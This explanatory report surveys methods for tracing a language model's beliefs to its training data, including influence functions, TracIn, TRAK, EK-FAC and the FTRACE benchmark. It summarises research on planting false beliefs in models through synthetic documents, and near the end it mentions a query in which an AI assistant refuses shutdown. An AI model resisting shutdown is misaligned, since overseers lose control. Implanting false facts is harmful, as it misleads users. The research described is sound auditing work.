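# Tracing a language model's beliefs to its training data

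## What it means to trace a model's belief to its training data

Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify the training documents that contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. A language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, learns nearly everything it can state about the world from an enormous collection of text, most of it web pages that nobody checked individually. An attribution method scores each of those documents by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers have used these scores to find mislabelled data and to study how models generalise. An auditor has the narrower aim of learning whether a claim comes from a trustworthy source.

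*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traces a model's wrong answer to its training data. The model completed the sentence "Présent is in the following language:" with "English", when the right answer was French. The paper's attribution method then ranked the 365 million passages of the model's training text by how much each contributed to the answer. The third-ranked passage was a web page that repeats many times a notice, unrelated to Présent, that an entry is "only available in English and All Languages".

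An auditor would ask whether the model would still have answered "English" if it had not been trained on that page. Here the mistake is obvious without tracing. Tracing is more useful when the auditor cannot check a claim, because the claim's origin may then be the only available reason to doubt it.

### How a document leaves its mark on a model

A language model is a long mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training runs the model on real documents and measures its loss at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise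 if that parameter increased slightly. Training adjusts every parameter by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of documents.

The model that answered "English" has 8 billion parameters and was trained on two passes through 160 billion tokens of web text. Each page made small changes to the same parameters as every other page, and the finished model contains only the combined result. Anyone looking for the source of an answer has to reconstruct it, because the model doesn't record which page contributed what.

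### What counts as a belief

In this report, a model's belief is a claim that the model asserts, or rates as likely, consistently across different wordings of the question. The word implies nothing about consciousness. A single answer to one prompt does not count as a belief, and there are experimental reasons for this restriction.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a model. They generated 40,000 documents consistent with a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained an existing 70-billion-parameter model on the mixture. They then tested the model indirectly, asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. For most of the planted claims, the trained models used the false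 fact in tasks like these. But a model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Two auditors who each used only one of these prompts would have reached opposite conclusions. Slocum and colleagues also tried instructing a model, in its prompt, to accept the false fact. The model did so in practical tasks but often gave up the claim when challenged.

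Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects with some noise. They gave models 16 different prompts for each of 500 cases in three domains (whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, how a social-science experiment came out). The prompts asked for probabilities, plain decisions, or bets at stated odds. They inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. This suggests that a capable model's answers usually reflect something stable, while a weak model's answers may not. However, the cases test judgements about situations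 described in the prompt, so applying the result to remembered facts is an extrapolation.

This matters for tracing because most methods start from a single string of text. Rewording that string changes the gradient and may change the ranking of documents. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by counting a fact as learned only if the model ranks the right answer first under three differently worded templates, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". The answer about Présent came from a single template, so by this standard it is an output that may or may not express a belief.

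### Support and influence

A document supports a claim if it states or entails the claim. It influences the claim if adding it to the training data, or removing it, would change the model's output. Documents often do one without the other.

Chang and colleagues' model correctly completed a sentence about the country of origin of the Munich Symphony Orchestra with "Germany". The training passage that their method ranked as most influential was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which gives the conductor, label and recording date but does not mention Munich or Germany. The listing may have strengthened a general association between orchestras named after European cities and the countries those cities are in, but the ranking does not establish this. When prompted for the place where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", and the top-ranked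 passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model with no information about a particular person may rely on statistical links between names and nationalities.

A document can also state a claim plainly yet have almost no influence on the model's belief in it. This happens when the belief is overdetermined, meaning that it has several sufficient sources. For example, thousands of pages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and removing any one of them would have no measurable effect on the belief, because the rest suffice.

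The field's terminology blurs the distinction between support and influence. Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for finding documents that entail a fact and "influence" for finding those that affect the model, while other authors use "attribution" for both. A supporting document shows an auditor that somebody published the claim, but not whether the model depends on that publication. An influential document affects the model but may not address the claim at all. The Amsterdam listing, for example, may be accurate in every detail, but its publisher's reliability has no bearing on where the Munich orchestra comes from.

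### From leaving a document out to the influence function

The direct way to measure influence is to delete the document, train the model again and compare. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on a document $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Suppose that training on $n$ documents found the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss, and that training without $z$ would have found $\theta^*_{-z}$. Let $q$ be the query, meaning the prompt together with the answer under investigation. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on $q$ is

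$$L(q,\theta^*_{-z}) - L(q,\theta^*).$$

If a document's score is positive, removing the document makes the answer less likely, so the document helped produce it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same sign convention, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence.

To get this number for every document takes $n$ retrainings, which is out of the question when a single training run costs as much as a large model's does. The influence function estimates it from the one model that exists. The idea comes from robust statistics, where Hampel introduced it in 1974, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into machine learning. Their first move is to replace the yes-or-no of deletion with a dial. Give document $z$ an extra weight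 $\epsilon$ in the training objective, and let $\theta^*_\epsilon$ be the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the document's own share of the average, which amounts to removing it. Now, at a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every setting of the dial

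$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i,\theta^*_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, brings in the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

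That is how the parameters respond to the dial. The chain rule turns it into a response of the query loss, and multiplying by $-1/n$ carries the dial to the point of removal:

$$L(q,\theta^*_{-z}) - L(q,\theta^*) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Koh and Liang's own formula has the opposite sign, because it measures the effect of adding weight to a document.

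The document gradient gives the direction in which $z$ pulls the parameters, and the query gradient shows which parameter shifts matter for the answer. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the resistance of the other training data. In directions where the loss has high curvature, the other documents hold the parameters in place, so the same pull moves the parameters much less than it would in a flat direction.

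Suppose the training "documents" are the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, the model is a single parameter $\theta$, and the loss on a value $z$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The parameter with the lowest average loss is the mean, 5. Removing 11 lowers the mean to 3.5, a shift of −1.5. The influence-function formula estimates this shift from the gradient of the loss on 11, which is $5 - 11 = -6$, and the Hessian of the average loss, which is 1. These give a rate of change of 6 per unit of weight added to 11. Removing 11 changes its weight by $-1/5$, so the predicted shift is −1.2.

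Now let the query be the value 4. Its loss is 0.5 with all five numbers in place and 0.125 without the 11, a change of −0.375. The query gradient is $5 - 4 = 1$, so the formula predicts $\tfrac{1}{5} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.2$. The sign is right: the 11 was making the model worse at predicting 4. The size is more than three times too large, and a loss that starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero has no room to fall by 1.2. The formula follows a straight line, whereas the real loss falls to zero as the mean passes 4 and then climbs again. The same calculation for all five values gives:

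| Value removed | New mean | Actual change in query loss | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.75 | +1.031 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 5.5 | +0.625 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 5.25 | +0.281 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 3.5 | −0.375 | −1.2 |

The predicted order, from most helpful to most harmful, matches the true order. But an auditor who ranked the training values by the size of their predicted effect, ignoring its sign, would put 11 first, though its true effect is only the third largest. The training value identical to the query, 4, helps less than 2 or 3 because the mean is above the query and smaller values pull it down more. As in the Munich case, the item that contains the answer is not the one the answer depends on most.

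Much of the error in size comes from having so few values. For a mean, the true shift is the predicted one times $n/(n-1)$, a factor of 1.25 with five values and 1.001 with a thousand. The approximation is good for simple models trained on plenty of data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a model with a bowl-shaped loss, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

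### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that $\theta^*$ is a true minimum, where the gradient is zero, that the curvature is positive in every direction, and that training has converged. A flat direction leaves $H$ without an inverse, and a downward curve reverses the predicted response. Neural networks violate all three conditions. Many different sets of parameters fit the data about equally well, and engineers normally stop training before it reaches any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the formula as undefined in this situation.

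To fix this, practitioners substitute a version of the Hessian that never curves downward and add a small positive number $\lambda$, the damping term, to its diagonal. This always yields a number, but that number estimates the shift in a different problem. With $\lambda = 1$ in the five-number example, the predicted shift from removing 11 shrinks from −1.2 to −0.6, which is a poor estimate of the true −1.5. It is quite a good estimate of the −0.67 shift that occurs when a penalty holds the parameter near 5 as the 11 is removed.

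Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what this other problem is for neural networks. They split the distance between the influence estimate and real retraining into five parts:

- the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters;
- the pull of the damping term;
- the effect of starting from parameters that had not converged;
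- the error of following a straight line;
- the error of inverting the Hessian only approximately.

In each experiment they deleted 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and measured every part. The first three dominated in the neural networks they tried, from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model. Bae and colleagues call these three gaps and not errors, because they separate one well-posed question from another. What remains after setting them aside is a target named the proximal Bregman response function, the set of parameters that minimises

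$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\theta^s$ denotes the trained parameters, $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the model's prediction on training input $x_i$, and $D$ grows as that prediction moves away from the trained model's prediction. The middle term pushes the model to do worse on the document in question. The target is the model that results from forgetting one document while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

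On handwritten digits, across five network designs, the correlation of influence estimates with the effect of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlation with the new target ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Agreement on rank order was weaker, falling to 0.52 for one network, which matters because tracing a belief produces a ranked list of training examples. These were small networks, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the same target for far larger language models, with further approximations to make the curvature feasible to compute.

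Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately measure something other than what people thought they measured. They argue that this is good enough for finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model that had never seen a particular page would make the claim. That question is about training from scratch, where the correlations were close to useless. An influence score can still be a sensible way to pick out documents for a closer look, but it does not by itself show that the model would have answered differently without a given page.

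Even retraining from scratch is an imperfect reference point. Training begins from random parameters and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models, and a single retrained model may drop or keep a belief by chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the influence of an example as the difference between two distributions of models, one trained with the example and one without. In a small regression task, the example whose removal most changed the average prediction was not the one whose removal most changed the spread of predictions. The paper also shows that influence functions can be derived as a limit of differentiating through the training process step by step, without the original assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped.

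That step-by-step differentiation is also an attribution method itself. It takes more computation and tends to work better in experiments. One recent version, MAGIC, computes the exact first-order effect of a document on one particular training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checks MAGIC's predictions by resuming training from a saved state with the data in the same order, which removes chance from the comparison, and finds that their validity depends on the training setup. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson from this line of work that researchers should distinguish the quantity they want from the approximation they use to get it. Two methods can trace the same belief to different sources without either being wrong, because they may be estimating different quantities.

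### Three kinds of evidence and two measures

Gradient methods, the influence function among them, need the finished model and the training text. They aim at influence. Text search needs only the training text and aims at support. The standard tool is BM25, a keyword ranking that Robertson and colleagues described in 1994. It scores a document $d$ by adding up a contribution from each query word $w$ that the document contains:

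$$\sum_{w} \mathrm{IDF}(w)\;\frac{c(w,d)\,(k+1)}{c(w,d) + k\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

The factor $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ is large for words that occur in few documents, so "Munich" counts for more than "country". The count $c(w,d)$ is how often the word appears in the document. The fraction around it makes each repetition add less than the last and lowers the scores of long documents, and the constants $k$ and $b$ control how strong these effects are. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it returns the same list for every model, including one that never trained on the collection. A high BM25 score is therefore evidence of support but only weak evidence of influence.

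The third kind of evidence is provenance records, which are kept separately from the model and document where the training data came from. A record can establish that a page was in the training set, which site it came from and when it was collected. It does not show what the page supports or influences. But judging a source unreliable means judging its publisher, and neither gradients nor matching words identify publishers. A trace will therefore usually need to lead back to a provenance record if it is to lower anyone's confidence in a claim.

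Researchers compare methods using claims whose right documents they already know, checking how highly each method ranks those documents. Precision@k is the share of the top $k$ documents that are right. Standard recall@k is the share of all the right documents that appear in the top $k$. If three sentences in a collection state a fact and a method places one of them in its top ten, its precision@10 is 10 per cent and its recall@10 is 33 per cent. Chang and colleagues instead define recall@10 as the proportion of facts for which at least one supporting document appears in the top ten, so this fact would count as a full success. They also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all facts of one divided by the position of the first right document.

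The choice between the measures depends on how many right answers exist. In Chang and colleagues' collection of 19.6 million sentences, an average of 2.5 sentences state each fact, so even a perfect method could not average more than 25 per cent precision@10. Sindlinger and colleagues report precision, and use only facts whose two entities appear together at least ten times in the training text. Scores from the two studies therefore can't be compared without knowing what each study counted.

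Both measures also depend on which documents count as "right", and that word is ambiguous. If the right documents are those that state the fact, a gradient method scores nothing for correctly identifying the Amsterdam listing as influential, and BM25 can get a perfect score by retrieving pages the model does not depend on. To test influence, an experimenter has to change the training data and see whether the belief changes. This can be done by adding documents or by training a second model without the documents in question, which is called counterfactual retraining.

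An auditor facing a suspect claim has two questions to settle. The first is whether anyone can find the documents that the model's belief depends on, and not merely documents that agree with it. The second is whether, when a trace leads to an unreliable or poisoned source, the tracing method's hits outnumber its false alarms by enough to justify lower confidence in the belief.

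## The first fact-tracing benchmark: keyword search against gradients

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first quantitative benchmark for tracing a language model's factual claims to its training examples, a task they named fact tracing. They found that BM25, a keyword search method that ignores the model, ranked the right documents higher than did methods that examine the model's gradients or internal activations. Later experiments changed how to interpret this result. Other researchers deleted the documents that the benchmark counts as right and retrained the model, and it still answered most of the questions correctly.

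### Building the benchmark

The benchmark, FTRACE, starts from a pretrained model and a set of facts it gets wrong. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on sentences stating those facts until it answered correctly. In principle, the model must have learned the facts from those sentences.

FTRACE-TREX applies this method to real facts. Its training sentences come from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts labelled semi-automatically with the facts each sentence expresses. For each fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues blanked out the subject or the object and trained the model to fill the gap, which gave 1.56 million training examples. The queries are short template sentences from a separate dataset, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". The correct documents for a query are all the sentences labelled with the same fact. On average, a query has 83 supporting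 examples, counting each blanked version of a sentence separately.

The model was mT5-base, which is multilingual and has 580 million parameters. Its top three answers included the right one for 24 per cent of the queries before fine-tuning and 47 per cent afterwards. Akyürek and colleagues evaluated the methods on queries where the right answer was missing from the top three before fine-tuning and came first afterwards.

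FTRACE-SYNTH uses invented facts, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining. Its 5,000 entities have numbers for names and are linked at random by 37 relations, such as "was born in". Each entity has four spellings ("entity-4", "4-entity", "entity-IV", "IV-entity") and each relation has two phrasings, so a query and the sentence that answers it may share few words. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on these facts from zero to 81 per cent.

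Scoring every training example took too much compute, so each method ranked a short list for each query. The list combined all the right examples with BM25's top 100, 100 examples that had the same answer as the query, and 100 random ones. Leaving out wrong examples can only move the right ones up, so a method that loses to BM25 on the short list would also lose on the full collection, though one that wins on the short list might still lose on the full collection.

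### TracIn

The gradient method in the comparison was TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020. While an influence function estimates what would have happened if a document had been left out of training, TracIn adds up how much the steps taken on that document over the training run helped with the query.

A training step on document $z$ moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_t - \eta\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the query $q$ by

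$$\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The product is positive when a step that improves the prediction of $z$ also improves the prediction of $q$. Adding up the $K$ steps taken on $z$, and leaving out the step size as Akyürek and colleagues do, gives the score

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla L(q,\theta_{t(k)})^{\top}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{t(k)}).$$

In practice the sum runs over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Akyürek and colleagues used three.

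The formula has no Hessian, so it doesn't account for what the other documents would have done. In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, suppose training moved the parameter from 0 to 5, with a checkpoint at each end. For the query 4, the value 11 scores $(-4)\times(-11)=44$ at the start and $1\times(-6)=-6$ at the end, for a total of 38. The value 4 scores 17, and no other value comes close to 11's total. Yet 11 is the only value whose removal improves the prediction of 4. TracIn gives 11 a high score because it produced a large early step towards the query, although the other values would have moved the parameter there without it.

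Akyürek and colleagues corrected for large gradients by dividing each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine similarity. They also rescaled the gradients as the training algorithm had done. Omitting the first correction lowered the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) by as much as 0.33, and omitting the second lowered it by as much as 0.07.

They also tested an embedding method, which averages the model's internal activations for each text into a vector and ranks training examples by the similarity of their vectors to the query's. The table uses the standard version of recall@10:

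| Method | Real facts: MRR | Real facts: recall@10 | Invented facts: MRR | Invented facts: precision@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any example with the same answer | 0.15 | 10% | 0.36 | 30% |
| BM25 | 0.78 | 61% | 0.88 | 52% |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 0.49 | 56% | 1.00 | 99.5% |
| Embeddings, fine-tuned model | 0.64 | 58% | 1.00 | 97% |

### Why keyword search won on real facts

BM25 benefited because the queries and the Wikipedia sentences usually give people and places the same names. It also searched for words from both the question and the answer. For the query about Mishal Husain, whose answer is the BBC, BM25's top two results were versions of a sentence about Husain taking over a role on a BBC spelling programme. TracIn also ranked that sentence first, but its next results were about a physicist and a man from Sarawak who share her surname.

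Gradients had another problem, which Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. If a model already predicts a missing word almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero and so is the gradient, which leaves TracIn little to measure. The text used to pretrain mT5 included all of Wikipedia, so even where the model answered a query wrongly before fine-tuning, the right answer may have been "close to the surface" and fine-tuning may have contributed little. TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining, where its MRR was 0.62, than with checkpoints from the fine-tuning that made the model's answers correct.

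On the invented facts, which remove both handicaps, TracIn and the embedding method beat BM25. So gradients can identify the source of a new fact among a few hundred candidates, though this result is an upper limit on how well they would do in a full search. On real facts, BM25's advantage has persisted with newer models. *DATE-LM* (2025) includes an adapted version of the benchmark with 285 facts, ten supporting examples for each, and 5,000 irrelevant examples. On the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1b, BM25's MRR was 0.68 and the best gradient method's was 0.35.

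### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a gradient method that does account for the other training data. The method approximates the neural network with a logistic regression, the kind of model for which influence estimates had worked well in Koh and Liang's test.

The approximation depends on a choice of output. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, TRAK works with the log-odds, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The ordinary training loss can then be rewritten as

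$$-\log p = \log\left(1+e^{-f}\right),$$

which is the loss of a logistic regression with output $f$. In a neural network $f$ is a complicated function of the parameters, so TRAK replaces it with its straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. Each training example then enters the regression as a list of numbers, the gradient of $f$ on that example. For an answer of several tokens, TRAK adds up the log-odds of the tokens.

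The model that Park and colleagues traced has 300 million parameters, so each gradient has 300 million entries, and the curvature matrix would have $9\times10^{16}$. TRAK therefore multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix $P$, which compresses it to a much shorter list, $\phi(z)=P^{\top}\nabla f(z)$. Each number in this list is a randomly weighted sum of all the original entries. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved that, with high probability, this kind of compression roughly preserves the products between gradients, which the scores depend on. With 4,000 numbers per example, as in several of Park and colleagues' experiments, the curvature matrix has 16 million entries.

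For a query $q$ and a training example $z_i$, the score from one model is

$$\phi(q)^{\top}\left(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of all the training examples. The inverse matrix does the job of the inverse Hessian in the influence function, and the factor $1-p_i$ gives less weight to examples that the model already predicts confidently. TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, to reduce the effect of chance in training. Finally it shrinks all the scores towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero.

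Park and colleagues tested how well such scores predict the results of retraining. They trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset, predicted each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its half, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. On a two-class image task, the correlation was about 0.10 when TRAK used one model and about 0.5 when it used 100. Removing the inverse matrix lowered the correlation from 0.50 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that comparing gradients directly, as TracIn does, leaves out something important.

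On FTRACE-TREX, however, TRAK reached an MRR of only 0.42, compared with 0.77 for BM25 and 0.09 for TracIn. The experiment used a smaller model than Akyürek and colleagues had. TRAK's score depended on the short candidate list, since Chang and colleagues later measured an MRR of 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences.

### Deleting the labelled evidence

Park and colleagues ran a removal test to find out why TRAK, which had predicted the results of retraining so well, did so badly here. They took 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning and prepared three reduced training sets. One lacked the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, another lacked BM25's top 500 for each fact, and the third lacked every example labelled as stating any of the facts. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on each set and averaged the results over eight models.

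| Examples deleted | Number deleted | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's choices | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled supporting examples | 10,780 | 12% |

The pretrained model answered none of the 50 queries correctly. Park and colleagues then fine-tuned it on data from which they had deleted all the labelled evidence, and it answered about 88 per cent correctly. Redundancy among the labelled sentences can't explain this, because none of them were left, so the model must have got the answers some other way.

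Akyürek and colleagues had anticipated several such routes. A model can infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying that he was born in Honolulu, but T-REx mostly labels sentences that state a fact literally. The labels also contain errors, although Park and colleagues doubt that errors alone could produce such a large difference. If the model had nearly learned a fact from Wikipedia during pretraining, fine-tuning on other sentences may have been enough for it to produce that fact.

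Park and colleagues add that a model might learn from the form of a sentence. For example, it could read "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" and work out that a person from Korea is Korean. The benchmark's 31,479 queries share only 2,266 distinct answers, so a model that learns which answers suit which kinds of question can get many facts right without having read them.

These experiments show that the benchmark's "ground truth" records which sentences support a fact, not which ones influenced the model, though they don't show which route the model took for any particular fact. BM25's MRR of 0.77 therefore measures only how well it finds sentences that state a fact. Park and colleagues call the search for supporting documents fact tracing and the search for causes behaviour tracing. They conclude that TRAK's low score is an artefact of the benchmark.

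The removal test also has weaknesses. It deleted far more examples for TRAK than for the labelled evidence, and it measured every fall from an assumed accuracy of 100 per cent because the original model had answered all 50 facts correctly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, repeated the test with 11,522 deletions for every method and with control models retrained on the full data. The controls answered only 86 per cent of the facts on average, because models trained with different random seeds learn slightly different facts. If Park and colleagues' models varied as much, chance alone could explain their falls of 10 and 12 per cent, and TRAK's true effect would be nearer 20 per cent than 34.

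Compared with these controls, deleting all the labelled evidence lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, which confirms that the model mostly did not depend on it. Deleting the examples BM25 selected lowered accuracy by 15 points. TRAK's advantage was less robust. Yu and colleagues computed its scores from a single model, whereas Park and colleagues had averaged over several. Deleting the examples TRAK selected then lowered accuracy by only 8 points, though changing the loss used in the scores increased the drop to 40 points.

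Deleting the examples chosen by this improved version of TRAK also lowered accuracy on other facts involving the same relations by 12 points, compared with 1 point for deleting the labelled evidence. Yu and colleagues infer that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the model how to answer a type of question, and some bear on the particular fact.

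## Influence functions on models of up to 52 billion parameters

In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic computed influence functions for a language model about 90 times the size of the one in the FTRACE benchmark. Their paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, describes how they made the calculation feasible and what kinds of text it identified as influential. In 2024, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the same method to models from another company, Cohere. Their paper, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compares factual questions with simple mathematics. In both studies, many documents usually had a small influence each on an answer. When the models worked out an answer step by step, the most influential documents rarely contained that answer.

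### EK-FAC step by step

The influence formula multiplies the query gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. For 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. An older method, LiSSA, approximates the product through repeated small corrections, without writing the matrix down. It often needs thousands of corrections, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query.

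Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which replaces the full matrix with one whose structure simplifies the computation. They estimated the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of retraining from scratch.

Grosse and colleagues first divided the curvature matrix into blocks, one per layer, by assuming that the gradients of different layers are uncorrelated. A transformer, the standard design for a language model, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. The researchers computed influence only through the perceptrons, which hold most of the parameters and where earlier research had located factual knowledge.

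A block is still too large. Consider a layer that turns $M$ inputs into $P$ outputs. At a single token, the gradient for the weight connecting input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_i g_j$, where $a_i$ is the input and $g_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. The block holds the average product of these gradients for every pair of weights. The Kronecker factorisation assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently, so that

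$$\mathbb{E}[a_i g_j\, a_k g_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_i a_k]\;\mathbb{E}[g_j g_l].$$

This splits the block into a matrix $A$ of input averages, with $M^2$ entries, and a matrix $S$ of output-gradient averages, with $P^2$ entries. If $M$ and $P$ are both 10,000, the block has $10^{16}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ have $10^8$ each. The block's inverse splits in the same way, so if the layer's query gradient is written as a $P\times M$ matrix $V$, the product in the influence formula is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

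The independence assumption can be badly wrong. For example, a layer might have one weight, with an input and output gradient that are both 2 on half the tokens and both 0 on the other half. The average squared input and the average squared output gradient are then both 2, so the factorised curvature is 4, while the true average of $(ag)^2$ is 8. Without damping, the factorised version would therefore double the influence that passes through this weight.

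The eigenvalue correction repairs this kind of error. EK-FAC finds the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which together define $MP$ directions in the layer's parameter space. The plain factorisation assigns each direction a curvature by multiplying one number from $A$ by one from $S$. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the average squared gradient along each of them:

$$G \approx (Q_A\otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^{\top}.$$

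The columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ are the eigenvectors, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the measured values. In the one-weight example, the stored value is 8. Damping adds $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of $\Lambda$, and inverting the matrix then only requires dividing by these sums. Each model needs only one fit, which can be reused for any number of queries.

On a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the proximal Bregman response function about as well as LiSSA's did, and better than a plain product of gradients. The plain product also gave top ranks to sequences with no noticeable relation to the query. Grosse and colleagues did not check whether the proximal Bregman response function predicts the effect of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues later found, in experiments on much smaller models, that EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction did not clearly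 improve attribution.

### Choosing which documents to score

Once the curvature problem was solved, the training gradients became the main computational bottleneck. Computing one for every sequence in the corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining the model, and a naive search would repeat this for each query.

As one remedy, Grosse and colleagues used a keyword filter. They ranked the training sequences by TF-IDF, in a variant close to BM25, and computed influence only for the top 10,000. This biases the results toward sequences that share words with the query. If two queries return different documents, the difference may come from the filter rather than the model.

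For most of their results, they therefore scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each. They compressed the query gradients enough to keep dozens in memory, so they could compute each training gradient once and compare it with all of them. From the distribution of scores, they estimated that for most queries, a random scan of about 5 million sequences would find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. So the filter efficiently finds influential text that shares the query's wording, but finding the rest requires a random scan. Even 10 million sequences were a fraction of the corpus, and Grosse and colleagues expected that they had missed some sequences more influential than those they found. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because a random sample will probably miss the single page behind an obscure claim.

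### What changed with model size

The study compared models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. One query was a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. For the smallest model, a highly ranked sequence was a court document about the clips that secure a lift. For the largest, it was a passage that adds up how many friends each of four girls has. When the query was an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down, the smallest model's top sequences shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". The largest model's top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay.

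In the larger models, English training text also influenced queries in other languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the influence scores. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. A false claim that a model makes in Turkish may therefore have English sources, which a search for Turkish keywords would miss.

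The results were different for simple facts. For a prompt about how economists measure inflation, with the answer "the Consumer Price Index", influential sequences contained the necessary information even in the smallest model. This is encouraging for tracing factual beliefs, though Grosse and colleagues looked at few such queries.

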